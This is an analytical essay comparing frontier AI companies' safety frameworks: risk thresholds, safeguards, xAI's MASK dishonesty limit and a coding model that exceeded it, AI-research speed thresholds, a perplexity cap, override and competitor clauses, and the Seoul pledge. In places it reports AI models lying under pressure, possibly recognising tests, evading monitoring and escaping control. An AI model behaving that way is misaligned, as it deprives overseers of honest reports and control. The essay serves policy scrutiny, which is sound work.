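Other companies describe the required security in words. G42's framework, which SaferAI helped to write, has the top score here, 90%. Its standard is that even a state-sponsored group should be "highly unlikely" to obtain the weights of G42's most sensitive models. Meta (75%) would restrict access at its critical level to a small number of experts. OpenAI scores 10% because it does not say how much security is enough. Amazon describes its defences over nearly three pages and names the encryption standards it uses, which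 earns it the best mark on a separate item for security measures, but it does not say which attackers those defences must be able to stop.

On misuse, no company scores above 10% for measurable thresholds. OpenAI scores highest for thresholds stated in words, at 75%. It aims for the model to resist jailbreaks, for monitoring to detect harmful use, and for riskier access to go only to vetted users. The Anthropic policy that SaferAI assessed required that realistic attackers be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" seriously dangerous help. Meta promised to reduce the risk to "moderate levels". These are sensible aims, but a tester couldn't use them to decide whether a model passes if one jailbreak in a hundred works, or one in ten.

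FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. If an outside group can estimate this cost, a developer with full access to its own model could set a minimum acceptable cost. The right minimum would be debatable, but the company could publish one and test against it.

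For harmful actions by the model itself, eight of the twelve companies score zero. OpenAI scores highest, at 50%, for listing conditions that would make a misaligned model safe enough, such as the model being unable to carry out tasks autonomously. Stelling and colleagues object that these conditions describe how the model should behave but not how to show that it does. This is the hardest of the three problems because there is no agreed test for whether a capable model would act against its developers, and a model might behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested.

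### Why a danger level and a safeguard level have to match

A framework could set precise thresholds for both danger and safety and still be unsound. Suppose a company says that once its model can help a novice to a stated degree, its safeguards must stop 99% of the people who try to misuse it. Both thresholds are measurable, but whether 99% is enough depends on factors that neither includes.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose 1,000 people a year seek the model's help with a biological weapon, the safeguards stop all but ten, and the model's help gives each of those ten an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of succeeding. This adds 0.001 attacks a year (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.0001), or one every thousand years on average. If each attack would kill 5,000 people, the expected toll is five deaths a year.

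If the next model gave ten times as much help, the expected toll with the same safeguards would rise to fifty deaths a year. To bring it back to five, the company would have to stop 99.9% of would-be attackers, or 99.99% if ten times as many people also tried.

A calculation like this is a simple risk model. It connects the danger threshold to the safeguard threshold through the number of attackers, their chances of success and the harm they could do, and it produces a figure that the company can compare with its risk tolerance. Without a risk model, the company is guessing when it pairs the two thresholds, and even with one it needs a risk tolerance to judge the result.

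No company publishes a risk model with probabilities and severities. Meta and xAI get furthest with the first part of such a model, describing how the harm would happen. Meta maps causal pathways to its catastrophic outcomes, and xAI breaks the making of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps where its models should refuse to help. Nvidia has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but does not appear to apply it to particular scenarios. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, but does not connect the ratings to a model of how an attack would unfold.

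So the scores for justifying the pairings are also low. Nine companies get 10% or less. Google DeepMind scores highest, at 50%, because it gives reasons for its security levels. For example, it argues that a model capable of advancing AI research needs much stronger security because a thief could use it to build even more powerful models. That is a good reason for more security, but it doesn't explain why to stop at SL3 rather than go on to SL4, which a justified pairing would have to do.

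### The case for thresholds in words

Companies have a better argument for leaving out the numbers than the scores might suggest. Microsoft makes it briefly by appealing to flexibility. The Frontier Model Forum goes into more detail, comparing four places where a company could set a threshold.

A framework could limit the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. It could state an unacceptable probability and severity of harm. These are what people care about, but estimates of them are too uncertain to use reliably. It could describe a threat scenario and judge how much the model contributes to it, but realistic scenarios are difficult to define and test. Or it could name a dangerous capability, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a compelling compromise because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to it than computing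 power is.

This is a persuasive reason to prefer capability thresholds to a bare risk estimate, but it doesn't yet justify vague thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum favors capabilities partly because they can be measured, and a company loses some of that advantage when it writes "meaningful" without defining it.

The better argument for vagueness is that danger is hard to measure. The Frontier Model Forum says no single test is likely to settle whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, so developers should weigh several kinds of evidence together, and nobody yet knows which combination is enough. A company that commits to one benchmark score may find that the benchmark was measuring the wrong thing. It would then have to either stop a harmless model or explain why it ignored its own rule.

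A company that weighs several tests together can still say in advance what it expects of each. The Frontier Model Forum lists five abilities that would be strong signs that a model has crossed a threshold, including helping someone acquire materials, troubleshooting laboratory protocols for a weapon, and doing biological research autonomously. It then proposes asking whether the model performs these tasks "significantly better" than other available resources. This again leaves "significantly" undefined, but defining it would be easier for a specific task, because researchers can measure how much better a model is at troubleshooting a protocol.

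How much the vagueness matters also depends on what happens at the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum intends its biosafety threshold mainly as a trigger for further assessment or stronger safeguards. A rough threshold is adequate for that, since a company that is unsure can run more tests. It is much less suitable for the Seoul pledge, under which a company should altogether stop a model that crosses the threshold without adequate safeguards. The company then has a strong incentive to resolve any doubt in the model's favour.

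In the companies' partial defense, they also have little good practice to copy on tolerances, thresholds and halting. SaferAI's peer ceiling, the score for combining every company's best practice, is only 28% in these areas, against a median of 17%.

The figure can't be quite right. It equals OpenAI's score, which would mean that no other company beats OpenAI on any item, but several do. Meta scores 22% to OpenAI's 16% on risk tolerance, and Google DeepMind scores 50% to its 25% on pairing. Under SaferAI's weights, matching those two scores would raise OpenAI to about 33% (28 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.13 × 25), and matching G42's far higher score for security thresholds would add more. The corrected ceiling would probably still be the lowest of SaferAI's four dimensions, since the next lowest is 47%, so the companies' argument would still hold, but less strongly.

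A low top score can also mean that all twelve companies are able to do something but none wants to. This is probably true of measurable safeguards against misuse. The highest score for these is 10%, the same as for putting a probability on severe harm, even though measuring how often jailbreaks succeed is routine by comparison.

Few companies have taken a middle course between a firm number and a bare adjective. A company that doesn't trust any single score could still publish worked examples of test results that would count as meaningful uplift and results that would not. It could keep the freedom to weigh unexpected evidence, and outsiders would have something to compare with the next model's results. The Seoul text includes a similar request, for specific examples of situations that the company would consider intolerable. Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes partly does this for harms,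 but most of the frameworks still use adjectives to describe the evidence that a decision to stop would have to start from.

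## Do thresholds that contain numbers hold in practice?

Few companies have set numerical thresholds. xAI set two in its August 2025 framework and about a week later released a model that exceeded one of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have numerical thresholds for how much AI may speed up AI research, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed a numerical limit for all the leading developers to share. How useful these numbers are depends on what they measure, who measures it, and whether anyone outside the company would notice a breach.

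### xAI's limit on dangerous answers

xAI (2025), in its *Risk Management Framework*, sets two conditions for deploying a system. It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Both are safeguard thresholds, since they concern how a model behaves and not how much it knows.

The restricted questions come from a benchmark that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The benchmark is internal, so outsiders can't rerun the test and would learn of a breach only if xAI reported it. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the safety report on a coding model that xAI released later that month, gives no result for this benchmark. It gives an answer rate of zero on a broader set of requests for help with serious crimes, even when testers used jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, a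 public test in which the model has tools and can carry out harmful tasks itself, the answer rate was 17%. xAI's limit doesn't apply to AgentHarm, so this isn't a breach, but it shows that how safe the model looks depends on the test.

It is also hard to say whether 1 in 20 is strict. If every rephrased question had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of an answer after 14 attempts (1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51). The real risk could be far lower if the model's failures are all on the mildest questions. An average across the benchmark doesn't distinguish between these cases.

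### The MASK limit and the Grok releases

MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. A tester first asks the model a question neutrally, to find out what it believes, and then asks again in a situation that pressures it to lie. The tester might have it write as the spokesperson of a company with something to hide. xAI counts the model as dishonest on a question if its beliefs are consistent and it explicitly contradicts them, so honest mistakes and evasive answers don't count as lies.

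xAI uses MASK to judge the risk of losing control of a model, on the reasoning that a tendency to deceive makes that outcome more likely. The link is loose. A model that lies because a user has pushed it into a role is not necessarily one that would deceive its developers for its own purposes. xAI itself acknowledges that a model may recognise the test.

xAI published the framework on 20 August 2025. The model card for Grok Code Fast 1, dated 26 August, gives a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The limit was 50%.

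xAI wrote that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding and the company did not expect wide use as a general assistant. It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, since the training teaches the model to answer anything that doesn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. It also judged the overall risk low because the model was weaker than Grok 4 on every dangerous ability that xAI measured.

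The point about weaker abilities is reasonable, since a dishonest model is less worrying if it can't do much. But the framework doesn't make the MASK limit depend on ability or exempt coding models. The model card also weakens the argument about use. In it, xAI says it ran the same tests on Grok Code Fast 1 as on Grok 4 because people can use it as a general-purpose chat model. The Midas Project's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do. The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI never directly acknowledged breaking its own rule.

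xAI's later models landed much closer to the line. According to the Midas Project's article, Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. (The article calls this an "honesty rate" but places it just below the limit, so it presumably means dishonesty.) If a test has 1,000 questions, a score of 49% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so a result this close can't show that the true rate is under 50%.

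Whether a model meets xAI's limit can also depend on the settings a customer chooses. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for another xAI model, lists a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning switched on, which passes, and 63% with it off, which fails. xAI's limit doesn't specify which setting counts.

xAI could easily get a narrow pass by lowering the score in ways that wouldn't necessarily make a capable model easier to control. It could instruct the model not to lie, which it already does in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), or train it to dodge awkward questions instead of answering them falsely. A narrow pass isn't evidence of cheating, though.

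### The limits xAI left out

The 50% limit was very lenient to begin with, and the AI Lab Watch post calls it "comically bad". xAI gives no reason for choosing that figure, and it is hard to see why a model that lies on 49% of the questions should be safe enough to release when one that lies on 51% is not.

xAI's earlier *RMF Draft* (2025), published that February, listed stricter-looking numbers as possible limits for tests of dangerous knowledge. One was 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, and the best language models of January 2025 had already reached 35.4%. Another was 65% on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. xAI marked both as examples and said it would choose the real limits later.

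The August framework still names the two tests but sets no limit on either. Without safeguards, Grok Code Fast 1 scored 28.7% on the text-only questions of the virology test and 72% on WMDP's biology questions. Those scores would have exceeded both example limits if xAI had applied the limits to the model without safeguards. If xAI had meant them for the model with safeguards, staying under them would have been much easier, because a model that refuses to answer scores badly.

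xAI may have had good reasons to drop these limits. They were placeholders, and a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to whether somebody could make a weapon. But xAI kept a limit that most of its models could meet and left out limits that its models would have struggled with.

xAI also kept the freedom to change its benchmarks, and said it "may utilize" the framework's numerical thresholds. The same phrase is in the December 2025 version, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (xAI, 2025). xAI (2026) published another revision in June 2026.

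### How fast is too fast for AI research?

OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds for AI research by the speed of progress. The fear is that AI systems could improve their successors faster than people can check them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets one threshold at a generation of model improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's threshold is a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

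OpenAI's threshold is roughly a fivefold acceleration of research and Anthropic's is roughly a twofold one, though the baselines differ. A developer whose models made research three times as fast would probably have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

Showing that either company had crossed its threshold would require a unit of progress, measurements of the old and new pace, and evidence that AI caused the difference, all of which are hard to establish.

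"Generation" is a weak unit for OpenAI's threshold because OpenAI decides what to call a new generation. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, the threshold would be four weeks. OpenAI could release a model every month without crossing it, as long as each one was a smaller improvement than those of 2024. Whether an improvement is smaller depends on the measure used. Few users would call GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 the same generation, but Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that they are close together on one measure OpenAI has published, although almost three years separate them.

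Requiring the pace to last for several months guards against a false alarm, but it also means OpenAI would take longer to confirm that the threshold had been crossed. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would have trained three more generations by the time it had twelve weeks of evidence. Its framework includes an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, but sets no number for it.

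An index that combines many benchmarks into one score might be a better unit for Anthropic's threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes one. On its index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. By this measure, more than two years of the older kind of progress now fit into one, though it is unclear whether a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. Much of the speedup also presumably came from researchers discovering a better way to train models, not from AI doing the research.

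Anthropic has its own version of the index, which should give it better evidence than outsiders have. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, that version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic first published the scores only as a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, relies on values read off it.

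Even with perfect scores, Anthropic would still have to work out how much its models contributed. Suppose coding takes a third of a research project and AI makes the coding four times as fast. The project then takes 75% as long as before (2/3 + 1/12), which makes research 1.33 times as fast. If the coding took no time, research would still be only 1.5 times as fast. A company whose models write nearly all its code could therefore truthfully report that it is below Anthropic's threshold. To measure the overall speedup, it would need trials that compare whole research projects with and without AI, and only the company has the staff records and computing logs to run them.

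The two companies also attach different consequences to crossing the threshold. OpenAI's threshold is part of its Critical level, at which the company requires safeguards during development. Williams and Freund explain that under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". That version also removed a threshold that would be reached sooner, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The removed threshold was easier to picture than two years of progress in one year, and a company could test for it by giving the model an entry-level researcher's work.

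### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a much simpler number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It applies to a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text from a huge collection of data.

A language model reading a text it has not seen assigns probabilities to what comes next. Its error is larger when it gave less probability to the fragment that actually follows, and the average error is called the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which is a perplexity of about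 2.7, the same uncertainty as a choice between 2.7 equally likely options. By the time the loss had fallen to about 0.76, a perplexity of about 2.1, OpenAI's models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a "concrete milestone". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed people, and they want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. They call these limits "evolving", which Downes (2026), a short commentary of the same title, took as a fancy way of saying that there are none. That criticism is too harsh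 if a limit moves only after safeguards improve, though it would be fair if developers could move the limit whenever they liked.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for good results. Developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test. A cap on pretraining would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

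oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's post that support the objection about reinforcement learning. A lower loss means better prediction, and a higher index score means a more capable model.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

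A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher.

The limit could still be useful. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that when perplexity stays the same, openly released reasoning models improve about half as fast as the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behaved similarly, which Ivanov doubts one can assume, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, which would be a large effect for a policy meant to buy time.

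Gaming is harder to deal with. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives no probability to a letter that occurs in ordinary text, so it would comply with any limit. An auditor would spot this trick immediately, but might be unable to tell subtler ones from legitimate changes in training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still favour the proposal because it would slow the development of new capabilities. They expect that somebody would most likely notice egregious gaming, and that the standard could then be improved.

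They also note that Pachocki names nobody to judge compliance. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare their figures. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan's post raises the option of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. According to oaoage, Kaplan prefers to use several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Using several measures would close some of the gaps that a single number leaves, but measuring the speed-up would bring back the difficulties with Anthropic's own threshold.

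### Can a number bind a company?

xAI's MASK limit had most of what reviewers ask for: a public test, an exact figure and a published result. An outsider needed only two xAI documents, dated six days apart, to see the breach. Nobody could have caught a company so quickly for exceeding "meaningful" uplift. Yet xAI released the model anyway, so the number made the breach visible without preventing it.

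Some of these problems are easy to fix by changing the framework's text. A company that thinks coding models should have a different limit can say so in its framework, so that critics can object before there is a model to release. xAI made this exception in the model card, after it had the test result. A framework can also specify the test version, settings and margin of error, and require any replacement benchmark to have a limit at least as strict.

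Setting the right level for the limit is harder, because a precise number can make a lenient limit look strict. xAI needed to argue that a model that lies 50% of the time is still safe to deploy, and it did not. OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite problem, because their thresholds describe something that clearly matters but that nobody can measure well.

Publishing numerical thresholds also exposes a company to criticism that rivals with vaguer ones avoid. xAI looked bad over Grok Code Fast 1 because it had set a limit and then disclosed a score above it. Companies will have little reason to publish strict limits unless someone else can require testing and act when a model fails.

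## What wording lets a company go ahead anyway?

xAI released a coding model that exceeded one of its own limits. Even that breach is open to argument, because xAI had written only that it "may utilize" the limits. Most frameworks contain some wording that leaves the company free to proceed. The table sorts this wording into seven kinds, with examples mostly from the 2025 frameworks that reviewers read.

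| Kind of wording | Example | Effect on the Seoul pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive verbs | xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | xAI can keep the system running without breaking its word |
| Undefined standards | OpenAI deploys a High-capability model once its risks are "sufficiently minimized" | OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient |
| Executive override | OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject" its safety advisers' recommendations | One person can accept a risk that the advisers would not |
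| Uniqueness tests | Meta's critical threshold covers a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack | Meta need not stop if another model could do the same harm |
| Competitor clauses | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | A careless rival can lower the standard for everyone |
| Safeguards to be specified later | Google DeepMind plans "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations" | The company sets the standard once it has the model |
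| Right to amend | The Seoul text lets signatories' approaches "evolve" | The company can move a threshold before a model reaches it |

### "May", "sufficiently" and safeguards to be named later

Discretionary wording such as "may" is harmless when it concerns how a company acts. OpenAI, for example, lists "potential safeguards" for dangerous models without committing to any one of them, which is sensible if better ones might come along. Such wording matters much more when it concerns whether the company acts at all. xAI writes that it may shut down its own system, but it could do that without a framework, so outsiders can't learn from the statement what it will do. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use discretionary language for pausing, the central action in the Seoul pledge.

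An undefined standard can be easy to miss when the verb next to it is firm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says "we do not deploy" models with High capability until the company has sufficiently minimized the risks. That is as strong as the pledge itself, except that OpenAI judges what is sufficient. Meta also makes an exception for cost, which the Seoul text does not. At its critical level, Meta promises protection against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". It could decide that very expensive security was not commercially practicable and still be following its framework.

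Companies also tend to describe their safeguards in less detail as the danger rises. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI describes its security measures in detail for High-capability models but not for Critical ones. G42 defines its protections against misuse for only the first three of its four levels. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework described what safeguards against misuse should achieve at ASL-3, its standard for models that could help novices make weapons, but not at ASL-4, the next level up. For models that might act against their developers, the companies mostly describe research they intend to do.

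Some safeguard standards have to be left unspecified, because nobody can specify a safeguard that doesn't exist yet. But a company that fills in the standard later will already know which standard its model can pass. To address this, it could promise not to go beyond a given capability level until it has published the safeguards for that level.

### Who can overrule the safety advisers?

OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the CEO or someone the CEO designates, appoints the group's members and can reject its advice. Leadership can also decide without consulting the group, and OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership's final decisions include "accepting residual risks". Since OpenAI has not defined how small a risk must be, whoever accepts a risk in effect also decides whether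 it is small enough.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined these provisions using affordance analysis. An affordance, a concept from psychology that is common in design, is something an object makes possible for a particular person in particular circumstances. For instance, a speed bump gives drivers a reason to slow down, while a locked gate prevents them from getting through.

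Coggins and colleagues used the same vocabulary to classify the provisions of OpenAI's framework by whether they allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action by the leadership, the advisory group or the board's safety committee. Only demands and refusals cannot be worked around. They also compared the dangers OpenAI prioritises for testing with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at MIT.

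They found no demands in OpenAI's framework. By their classification, it requests tests for some of the risks in three of the 24 categories, safeguard recommendations from the advisory group, and board oversight of the CEO. The one refusal they list, which is the least flexible provision they found, protects the CEO's freedom to proceed by preventing the advisory group from blocking a decision by the leadership.

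Part of this result follows from the method. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework cannot demand anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That would be true of any published policy, however strict, so we can't use the absence of demands to judge whether OpenAI's framework is weaker than others. Their tables also leave out OpenAI's statement that it does not deploy High-capability models until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. And they conclude that the framework "encourages" releasing medium-capability models because OpenAI dropped the "medium" label, but dropping the label looks more like permitting release than encouraging it.

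The finding about the override is much stronger, because OpenAI states the power explicitly. The board can reverse a decision, which limits that power. Coggins and colleagues object that the CEO, Sam Altman, co-leads the board's safety committee, but they cite the 2024 announcement that created the committee. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would continue without him.

SaferAI gives OpenAI 90% each for having an advisory committee and for board oversight. It gives only 50% for the advisers' ability to challenge management, noting that leadership can go ahead without them. The Future of Life Institute recommended in July 2026 that OpenAI remove this override.

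At some other companies, it is unclear who could stop a release. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Version 3.0 of the company's framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function". At xAI, the institute found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

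A company can give the final decision to someone other than the CEO. Naver gives it to its board or the board's risk management committee. A board may be no more cautious than an executive, though, so it also matters whether outsiders would learn that the company had rejected its advisers' recommendation. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but that promise doesn't specifically mention disagreements with the Safety Advisory Group.

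### Harm that only one model could cause

Meta promises that it "will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. But a model reaches that threshold only if one of Meta's threat scenarios "would not occur without this particular model", so Meta can continue if every scenario could occur without it.

Suppose two companies each have a model that can guide an attacker through a cyberattack that nobody could have managed before. If either model were unavailable, the attacker would use the other. Neither model is essential, so neither is critical by Meta's definition, even though the attack would be impossible if neither existed. A model from a company that trails the leaders would rarely meet this definition, because a rival would usually have a comparable model already.

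Courts have dealt with a similar problem. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), describes someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues use the case to warn that AI companies may not escape liability by arguing that other companies would have caused the harm anyway.

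Meta's aim is reasonable, since there is little point in stopping a model that adds nothing to what people can find in a library. But Meta could achieve this by comparing its model with the tools available in a fixed year, as OpenAI does. Meta's lower thresholds are less exposed to the problem because they depend on how much a model helps an attacker, not on whether it is essential. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. SaferAI also criticises the wording, but still gives Meta 50% for halting.

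### Lowering safeguards because a rival has

Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies consider how their models' risks compare with those of other companies' models. Microsoft and Amazon do so indirectly, by asking what a model adds to the tools already available. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (in version 2.2 of its framework) went further and reserved the right to reduce their own protections.

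OpenAI's clause is the most restrictive. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases or develops a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" this and judge that lowering them would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

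Anthropic's clause had fewer conditions and applied earlier, when a rival was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it used the clause, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company relax security against theft if its model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. This is the easiest of the three clauses to defend, because a thief would gain very little by stealing a model when anyone can download an equally capable one.

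The argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards on one model do little good if an attacker can use another. Williams and colleagues reply that a company would have to get three difficult judgements right.

1. It has to establish that the rival's model is really as dangerous. Companies struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.
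2. It has to establish that the rival's safeguards are really weaker, although rivals keep some of them secret. Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models.
3. It has to establish that lowering its own safeguards would not add much to the total risk.

The last judgement depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, attackers would have to know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, become more common as more people use models with weak safeguards. For loss of control, a second risky model could add its own risk. If each model had an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance of at least one escape would be about 2%.

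Another problem with Anthropic's wording is that it let the company act on what it expected a rival to do. Koessler and colleagues had warned in 2024 that if companies take into account the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

Comparing risks with other companies' products is sometimes reasonable. European transport regulators use a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Because the benchmark is good current practice, standards should hold steady or rise. A competitor clause instead compares a company with whichever rival has the weakest safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

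### How small steps add up

A series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. In an example with invented numbers, four firms each impose 1 unit of risk on the world. One loosens its safeguards and moves to 3 units, and the others follow one at a time.

| Who loosens | Total before | Risk added | Added risk as a share of the total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 4 | 2 | 50% | 6 |
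| Second firm | 6 | 2 | 33% | 8 |
| Third firm | 8 | 2 | 25% | 10 |
| Fourth firm | 10 | 2 | 20% | 12 |

The total risk triples, yet each firm can truthfully say that its step raised the risk by a smaller percentage than the one before. All four steps add the same amount of risk, but each adds it to a larger total. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend stating increases in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

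OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would make little difference here, because the total would still reach 11.7 if each follower stopped at 2.9 units instead of 3. OpenAI's condition that it not meaningfully increase the overall risk could limit the total much more, but only if OpenAI specified how large an increase is meaningful and measured it from a fixed starting point. If the limit were a total of 7 units, for example, the second firm could not go as far as the first.

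The illustration assumes that each company's risk adds to the total, which is a better assumption for accidents and loss of control than for misuse. If every attacker had already moved to the first company's model, the other three might add very little risk by loosening their safeguards. Companies make this argument themselves, and it is sometimes right.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same pattern, warning that when companies compare a new model with the riskiest ones already available, each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that companies specify whether their baseline includes modern AI. OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline. Its threshold for biological weapons has a fixed one, but its competitor clause lets the required safeguards change with the rest of the industry.

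*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts residual risk, the standard concept in safety work, with marginal risk, the difference from a chosen baseline, which many AI developers now use. A model can have a high residual risk and a low marginal risk if a competitor's model is just as dangerous. Competitor clauses therefore let companies continue when marginal risk is low, even if the residual risk is at a level where they pledged in Seoul to stop.

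### Do frameworks with these clauses fulfil the Seoul pledge?

The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker graded the sixteen original signatories in February 2025. According to the press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, the best grade was Anthropic's B-, and six companies received an F. The group counted ten companies that had missed part of the commitments, and called the risk thresholds vague across all the companies. Anthropic's policy already had a competitor clause when it was graded.

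Tyler Johnston, the group's executive director, was particularly troubled by Meta's disclaimer "commercially practicable" and by Google's statement, since removed, that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Johnston asked whether he had missed something in the Seoul commitments that let companies abandon their promises when rivals did worse or when keeping them was bad for business. If not, he wondered whether policies with such disclaimers fulfilled the commitment at all. He would have minded less if the companies had labelled these policies as non-binding.

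The Seoul pledge has no exception for competitors or profits. A company could still claim to have technically kept it, because the company sets the thresholds itself. It could define a threshold by comparison with rivals, as Meta does, and then never cross it.

That defence is harder to make for Anthropic's old clause. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would ask the government to bring the risk down "to acceptable levels". This suggests that the risk would be unacceptable and that Anthropic would proceed anyway because most of the risk came from someone else. The Seoul pledge doesn't allow for that unless the signatories meant only the risk each model adds to everyone else's.

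The Seoul signatories openly reserved the right to amend their frameworks, provided they publish their reasons, and all twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for updates. Amendment may be the broadest of the seven routes, since a company that can rewrite a threshold doesn't need the others. The only check on it is the duty to give reasons, and Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification. They say that without a record of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has corrected a mistake or lowered its standards.

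A notice period would make amendments easier to trust. If a company could not apply a weaker threshold to models already in training, it would have less reason to change the rule to suit a model it was about to release.

### The case for flexibility

Companies have three good arguments for keeping some freedom to proceed.

AI companies' safety thresholds may be wrong, so an automatic halt could stop a harmless model. A company also needs the freedom to tighten a threshold that turns out to be too lenient.

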